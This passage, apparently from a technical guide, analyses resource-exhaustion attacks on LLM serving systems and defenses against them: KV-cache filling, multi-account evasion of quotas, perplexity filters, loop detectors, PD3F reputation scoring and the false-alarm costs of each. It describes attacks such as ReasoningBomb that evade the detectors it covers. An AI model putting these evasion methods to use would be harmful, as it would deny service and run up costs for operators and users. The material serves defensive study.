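Under fair queuing, legitimate heavy users may wait longer at busy times, but the scheduler doesn't refuse their requests. Fair queuing doesn't limit spending, however, because a single attacker can still use every idle GPU. An operator who pays by the hour or adds GPUs automatically therefore also needs a quota.

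### When shared memory fills up

Continuous batching already protects users from one another to some extent. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The test ran Qwen3-8B on one GPU with up to 16 requests per batch. When 50–75% of requests came from an attack that produces very long answers, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3–5.7%, and each later token took about 7% longer.

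This protection lasts only while the KV cache has free space. When vLLM interrupts a request to free memory, it later repeats much of that request's work. Under vLLM's default settings, if the first request in the queue doesn't fit in memory, smaller requests behind it must wait.

In the main tests, some of the older attacks were much more harmful than the first result suggests. The average wait on Qwen3-8B was 0.15 seconds without an attack. Two older attacks raised it to 0.85 and 1.80 seconds, and a third had no harmful effect. The server interrupted requests hundreds of times during the first two attacks and never during the third. A new attack aimed at the shared memory raised the average wait to 11.05 seconds. On a DeepSeek model, the average wait was 13.29 seconds under one older attack, compared with 5.31 under the new one.

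Operators should therefore treat continuous batching as a partial defense that depends on spare memory, and should watch how full the KV cache is. Wang and colleagues name four countermeasures that could help:

- **Memory quotas** limit how much of the KV cache one customer can hold. On a GPU with room for 270,000 tokens, a quota of 25% would allow two requests of 32,000 tokens. The quota has to cover all of a customer's accounts together. A strict quota also leaves memory unused when only one customer is active.
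- **Letting small requests pass** a large one that doesn't fit would keep the queue moving. But a steady stream of small requests could leave someone with a long document waiting indefinitely, so the server would need a maximum waiting time.
- **Fair queuing** would stop one customer's requests from holding up the whole line. It wouldn't free memory that running requests already hold, so answers could still appear slowly once they start.
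- **Output caps** limit how much memory each answer can take. Wang and colleagues doubt that strict caps are a good long-term solution, because tasks such as analysing a large codebase need long contexts.

They argue for these four measures but didn't test them. There is some indirect evidence for caps. Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as having a maximum context of 8,192 tokens, showed no increase in waiting time under attack. But the model also tends to end its answers early, and its time per output token still rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds.

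Wang and colleagues found that going from two GPUs to four greatly reduced other users' waiting time, and that eight neutralised the attack. They kept the strength of the attack fixed, so a larger one might still fill the extra memory. The operator also has to pay for eight GPUs instead of two, even when nobody is attacking.

Reserving memory from a pool that all users share can make delays worse. SGLang, another serving program, reserves space for up to 4,096 future tokens per request. One older attack raised the average wait for Gemma3-12B to 267 seconds on SGLang, compared with 3.5 seconds on vLLM. Wang and colleagues think the reservations are the reason, since they can use up the available space before the answers need it. Reserving tokens from each user's own allowance avoids this problem.

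### Attackers with many accounts

Per-user limits are less useful if an attacker can open many accounts. An attacker with *n* accounts has *n* token buckets and can use up to *n* × (*B* + *R* × *W*). Fair queuing has the same weakness. If ten honest users share a server with one attacker, the attacker gets at most about 9% of it when everyone is busy. With 90 accounts, the attacker gets 90%, and each honest user gets 1%. Similarly, 100 accounts at $5 each would use up the budget of the application with a $500 limit.

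*GateDrain* measures how much this matters, though in an image-recognition system, not an LLM service. A small model on each device handles easy images and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. The paper simulates the cloud queue using processing times measured on a GPU. Its defense, Bounded Escalation, sets a limit for each account, reserves queue space for authenticated users (those who have proved their identity) and gives their requests priority. An optional limit covers all unauthenticated users together.

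When the attacker used 25 accounts, a limit on each account cut authenticated users' 99th-percentile latency from 1,736 to 252 milliseconds. (Only 1% of requests take longer than the 99th percentile.) When the attacker spread the same load over 250 accounts, the limit had almost no effect. The other defenses gave these results against the 250 accounts:

| Defense | 99th-percentile latency, authenticated users | 99th-percentile latency, all legitimate users | Legitimate unauthenticated requests rejected |
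|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit on each account | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with global limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Priority alone protects authenticated users but makes everyone else wait much longer. The global limit brings latency down for both groups by rejecting more than half of legitimate unauthenticated requests. The latency figures exclude rejected requests, so the 85 milliseconds applies only to accepted requests.

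The rejection rate is high because legitimate unauthenticated users and the attacker share one global limit. The legitimate users sent about 6 requests a second to the cloud and the attacker sent 25, but the limit allowed only about 15 in total, so it rejects about half of each group's requests. By the same calculation, if the attacker sent 100 requests a second, the limit would reject about 86% of the legitimate requests.

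When the limit was loosened to 32 requests a second, the system rejected only 3.1% of legitimate unauthenticated requests, but latency for legitimate users as a whole rose to about 1.5 seconds. Authenticated users still had a latency of 76 milliseconds because they had priority. Without it, their latency would have been 1,623 milliseconds under the same global limit.

A rejected user in this system still gets an answer from the small model on the device. The paper estimates that the global limit lowers overall accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5%. An LLM service could similarly send excess requests to a smaller model, but without this fallback, rejected users get no answer.

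A global limit is therefore best kept as a last resort, with a separate share of capacity guaranteed to customers the operator knows. The operator can also make extra accounts less useful. Anthropic may give new organizations lower limits, which it raises as they build a usage history, and OpenAI raises limits as customers buy more credit. Other options are to apply one limit to all accounts that share a payment method or belong to the same company, or to lower the priority of users with suspicious histories, as PD3F does.

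New customers with legitimate large jobs have to wait for higher limits or ask for them. These measures also don't help when an attacker steals the key to an established account, because the attacker gets that account's high limits and priority. The account's owner then has to rely on its spending cap.

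## Detecting abnormal requests and runaway output

Limits and fair queues treat an attacker and a busy customer alike. A detector is meant to tell them apart so that the operator can act only against the attacker. It can check the prompt before the model starts, the output while the model writes, or the resources a request used, once it has finished. Later checks have more evidence, but by then the server has already done more of the computation the operator wanted to avoid.

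### Checking the prompt

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a small language model. For a prompt of *N* tokens, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

where *p* is the probability the small model gave to each token. A perplexity of 15 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and random strings score very high.

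The operator has to choose a perplexity threshold. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and set the threshold at the highest value among a set of ordinary factual questions. This rules out false alarms on those questions, but real users also paste in error logs, code and text in rare languages, which can have perplexity as high as an attack's. A threshold based on the service's own traffic would be safer.

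A filter that flags high perplexity works well against gibberish but badly against plain language. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured perplexity for three attacks on three models. Ordinary prompts scored 11.6–15.6, a gibberish attack scored 843–17,212, and an attack that relies on poisoned training data scored 197–287. But AutoDoS, which uses long, plainly worded prompts, scored only 3.4–3.6, so the filter can't catch it. Flagging very low scores too would probably block people who paste in contracts and forms.

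A language model can also judge whether a prompt looks like an attempt to waste computation. In the PD3F tests, such a judge caught every AutoDoS and gibberish prompt but missed the poisoning attack completely. The filter and the judge each caught attacks that the other missed, but the judge adds a model call to every request.

### Watching the output for loops

In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that once a model starts repeating itself, it quickly becomes more likely to repeat the same text again. A loop may therefore continue until the request reaches its output cap. Many servers apply a repetition penalty, which makes recently used tokens less likely, but Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Loop* that loops were still easy to trigger with the default penalties on. The repeats are often inexact, so a search for identical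 text can miss them. For example, a model might write the same command with a different file name each time.

Their detector, RecurrentDetector, compares the model's internal activity instead of its text:

1. For each token, it records which neurons in part of every layer are active, as a long list of on-off values.
2. It compares pairs of tokens. Their similarity is the share of neurons that are in the same state for both.
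3. For each token, it keeps the highest similarity to any other token in the sequence. This averaged about 0.85 in ordinary text and rose above 0.95 in loops.
4. Once the response reaches 400 tokens, a small neural network uses these values to estimate the probability of a loop. It repeats the check after each new token, and the server stops the response if it finds one.

Yu and colleagues start their detector at 400 tokens so that most ordinary answers finish before it runs. In ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 78% of responses are no longer than 400 tokens.

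The detector takes 0.36 milliseconds to run, compared with the 14–25 milliseconds that GPT-4o needed to generate a token. It may also need a lot of memory, which Yu and colleagues didn't measure. If the 36-layer model from the earlier examples has 12,288 of these neurons per layer, storing their states takes about 55 kilobytes per token, more than a third of what the KV cache needs. The detector needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API can't run it.

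The dataset contained 3,400 prompts: 1,000 from ShareGPT, 1,200 that had failed to cause loops, and 1,200 that had caused them, split evenly among six models. Yu and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. Average accuracy was 95.24%, with a false positive rate of 2.59%. Recall, the share of loops that the detector caught, varied widely:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
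|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.99 | 1.6% |
| Vicuna-v1.5-13B | 0.97 | 3.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.92 | 5.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.60 | 2.7% |
| Llama2-13B | 0.50 | 0.0% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well the detector catches loops. On Llama2-13B, accuracy was 95.2% even though the detector missed half the loops, because most of the test prompts were harmless. An operator should measure recall on the exact model the service runs.

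The test behind the false positive rate also included few long legitimate answers, since more than 99.7% of ShareGPT responses are under 2,000 tokens. A long table with similar rows, or a file of near-identical software tests, might look more like a loop than ordinary chat does.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because legitimate requests usually far outnumber attacks, even a false positive rate of 2.59% can make most alarms false. Suppose 0.1% of a million responses that run past 400 tokens, or 1,000, are attacks. At its average recall of 0.83, the detector catches about 830 of them. It also flags about 25,900 of the 999,000 legitimate responses, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct.

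In general, if *a* is the share of responses that are attacks, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*aR* / (*aR* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

If attacks made up 10% of responses, about 78% of alarms would be correct. The same detector could therefore be useful during an attack but do more harm than good on a normal day. If attacks made up only 0.1% of responses, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be correct.

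The operator can also compare the harm with the computation saved. With an output cap of 8,000 tokens, stopping 830 attacks at 400 tokens each saves at most 6.3 million tokens, or about 240 for each legitimate answer that the detector interrupts. That saving is far too small to justify the interruptions.

### Scoring users by what their requests cost

PD3F measures the resources each request used, and then adjusts how the server treats that user's later requests. Its Resource Index has two parts. The consumption index compares the request's run time *T*, peak GPU utilisation *G* and output length *L* with the averages for past legitimate requests:

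*I* = √(*T*² + *G*² + *L*²) / √(*T*₀² + *G*₀² + *L*₀²)

If an average request takes 10 seconds at 90% utilisation and produces 200 tokens, a request that takes 100 seconds at the same utilisation and produces 4,000 tokens scores about 18. Output length dominates the score because its values are much larger than the other measurements, so an operator may want to rescale them all first.

The tendency index measures how closely the request's pattern of run time, memory, input length and output length matches that of the average legitimate request, using a calculation much like a correlation. This helps distinguish a long document with a short summary from a short prompt with a very long answer. For both indexes, PD3F sets the normal range by taking the middle half of past legitimate values and extending it by a chosen multiple of its width.

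Each user starts with the same reputation score. If both indexes are normal, the score rises by *γ*/*I*, where *γ* is a setting, so requests that use fewer resources raise it more. If only one is normal, the score falls by *γ*. If both are abnormal, it falls by *γI*. With a starting score of 100 and *γ* = 5, the request above would lower its sender's score by about 90 points if its tendency index were abnormal too. Users who haven't had a turn for a while slowly regain points, up to the starting score.

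The server serves the users with the highest scores first, and also uses the score to set an output limit:

*L* = *L*min + (*S*/*S*₀)(*L*max − *L*min)

Here *S* is the user's current score and *S*₀ is the starting score. If the minimum is 1,000 tokens and the maximum is 8,000, a user with half the starting score has a limit of 4,500 tokens. Past that limit, PD3F keeps raising the probability of the end marker until the model stops. A score above *S*₀ would give a limit above 8,000, and a negative score would give one below 1,000, so the operator should restrict the limit to the intended range and keep a hard cap as a backup.

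PD3F can't limit the first attack from a new account because the score is still at its starting value. An attacker with many accounts can get one attack through from each.

### How PD3F performed

Under the AutoDoS attack, PD3F raised legitimate users' throughput by nearly 500% compared with serving requests in order of arrival. But Zhang and colleagues ran one request at a time, so a single long answer blocked everyone behind it. Modern servers use continuous batching, which removes much of that delay, so the gain on them would probably be smaller.

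Shortening the output accounted for much of the benefit. Without it, total processing time for Llama-70B under AutoDoS rose from 18,758 to 67,943 seconds. Since the schedulers in the main comparison allowed up to 4,096 tokens per answer, the tests don't show how much a lower fixed cap would have helped by itself.

PD3F can also slow down a service that is not under attack. Without an attack, legitimate throughput on Llama-70B fell from 0.63 to 0.38, a 40% drop, and total time rose by two-thirds. On the other five models, throughput changed by between −5% and +24%. Zhang and colleagues say PD3F preserves normal performance, which is fair for those five models but not for Llama-70B.

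The PD3F paper also states that the Resource Index produced no false positives, but its detailed results show some. On Mistral-7B, precision (the share of alarms that were right) was 0.93–0.95, so about one alarm in 15 to 20 was wrong. Precision depends on how common attacks are. If half the requests in that test were attacks, a precision of 0.93 with perfect recall would mean PD3F flagged about 7% of legitimate requests. At that rate, on a service where attacks are 0.1% of traffic, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right.

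The legitimate requests came from five benchmarks, mostly of short questions about maths, science and general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues note that a legitimate request for a long text could also score as unusually resource-intensive, but none appeared in their experiment. A service whose users write reports or large programs would need to test how PD3F scores such requests before relying on it.

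### Attacks that look like hard questions

Detectors work best against attacks that leave obvious traces. In the PD3F comparison, a language model that judged the output detected every gibberish and poisoning attack, but only 0–50% of AutoDoS attacks, depending on the model.

ReasoningBomb is much harder to detect because its prompts are short and coherent, and the reasoning they trigger resembles work on a hard problem. Liu and colleagues tested detection on Qwen3-32B with prompts that made the model generate 19,698 tokens on average. The perplexity filter and a GPT-4o judge together flagged 0.2% of the prompts. A GPT-4o judge that read the first 2,000 tokens of output flagged 1.3%, and all the checks combined flagged 1.6%.

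The judge read only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, because waiting for the full answer would have defeated the purpose of early detection. It flagged 1.1% of answers to ordinary competition maths problems, almost the same share as for the attacks. That was probably a single answer, since there were only 30 problems, each answered three times, but there is no sign that the judge could tell the two groups apart. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do better.

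A loop detector would probably miss these attacks too, as long as the reasoning stays on task and doesn't repeat. PD3F might flag them because it measures resource use rather than wording. But it might also flag the legitimate maths problems, which also led to long answers, averaging 12,662 tokens. Measuring resource use can't show whether the user had a good reason for a request that used a lot of resources.

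Sponge examples for image models can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary inputs. Some chips save energy by skipping neurons whose output is zero, and some sponge examples work by leaving fewer zeros to skip. An operator could monitor the share of active neurons, but *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) found that ordinary photos with large areas of uniform colour can have the same effect. On the image model ResNet-18, the average photo activated 59% of the measured neurons, and two kinds of sponge example activated about 67%. The 100 most demanding photos in a standard collection activated 68%, so a threshold low enough to catch the attacks would flag those photos too.

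### The lack of adaptive testing

An adaptive attacker can change the attack until the detector no longer flags it. In their September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues conclude that none of the defenses they reviewed gives comprehensive protection, and that researchers hadn't tested any of them against an adaptive attacker trying to cause delays.

The survey itself includes an exception, the image system in *GateDrain*. Researchers tried twelve ways of cleaning up images before processing, such as compressing them or adding noise. Adaptive attacks defeated all twelve, and at least 99.8% of the attack images again reached the larger model in the cloud.

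This doesn't prove that detectors for language models would fail in the same way. But the recall figures for RecurrentDetector and PD3F come from attacks that weren't adapted to evade those detectors, so operators should expect lower recall against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

### When false alarms deny service

If the server blocks every request that a detector flags, each false alarm denies service to a legitimate user. An attacker can also trigger alarms on purpose. Gu and colleagues describe safety checkers that withhold a model's answer when they can't confirm it is reliable, so an attacker can block answers by repeatedly triggering the check. In tests on robots, short phrases that sounded like safety warnings triggered an emergency stop up to 98.3% of the time, without increasing the model's computation.

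Reputation scores carry a similar risk when many people share an account. If a company's application sends all its users' requests under one key, a single malicious user can lower the score for everyone. In the example above, halving the score would cut every user's limit from 8,000 to 4,500 tokens. The company can avoid this by giving each user a separate identifier, if the server keeps a score for each one.

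The harm also depends on what the server does after an alarm:

| Response | Effect on an attack | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block or stop the request | Frees the GPU and memory immediately | The user gets no answer or only part of one |
| Lower the user's priority | Protects other users at busy times, but may not reduce the total work | The user waits longer at busy times |
| Lower the output cap | Limits the work but doesn't stop it immediately | None, unless the answer exceeds the new cap |

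In the base-rate example, the operator could respond to an alarm by lowering the cap from 8,000 to 2,000 tokens instead of stopping the response at 400. In ShareGPT, 22% of responses are longer than 400 tokens and fewer than 0.3% reach 2,000, so at most about 1.4% of the responses that pass 400 tokens reach 2,000. If false alarms are equally common at all lengths, the lower cap would cut off about 350 legitimate answers instead of 25,900. That number would be higher if long answers cause more false alarms, which seems likely. For each attack, the lower cap would still save 6,000 of the 7,600 tokens that stopping it at 400 would save.

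Lowering priority is the mildest response when the server has spare capacity, but it does little against denial of wallet, because the attacker's requests still run eventually. Blocking makes more sense when the evidence is very strong, such as thousands of tokens of nearly identical text.

Before turning on automatic responses, an operator can run the detector for a week or two without acting on its alarms and have someone review a sample of them to estimate the false positive rate on real traffic. That traffic includes the long and unusual requests that the published tests mostly left out.

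TrackShield, the video-tracking defense, combines a permanent hard limit with alarm responses of varying severity. Under attack, the hard limit alone cut tracking time from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds per frame. Adding the alarm responses, which include deleting objects that are probably fake, cut it to 6.27 milliseconds. On normal video, a standard tracking-accuracy score fell by 0.97 points with a cautious alarm threshold, but from 57.19 to 14.70 with the most aggressive one.
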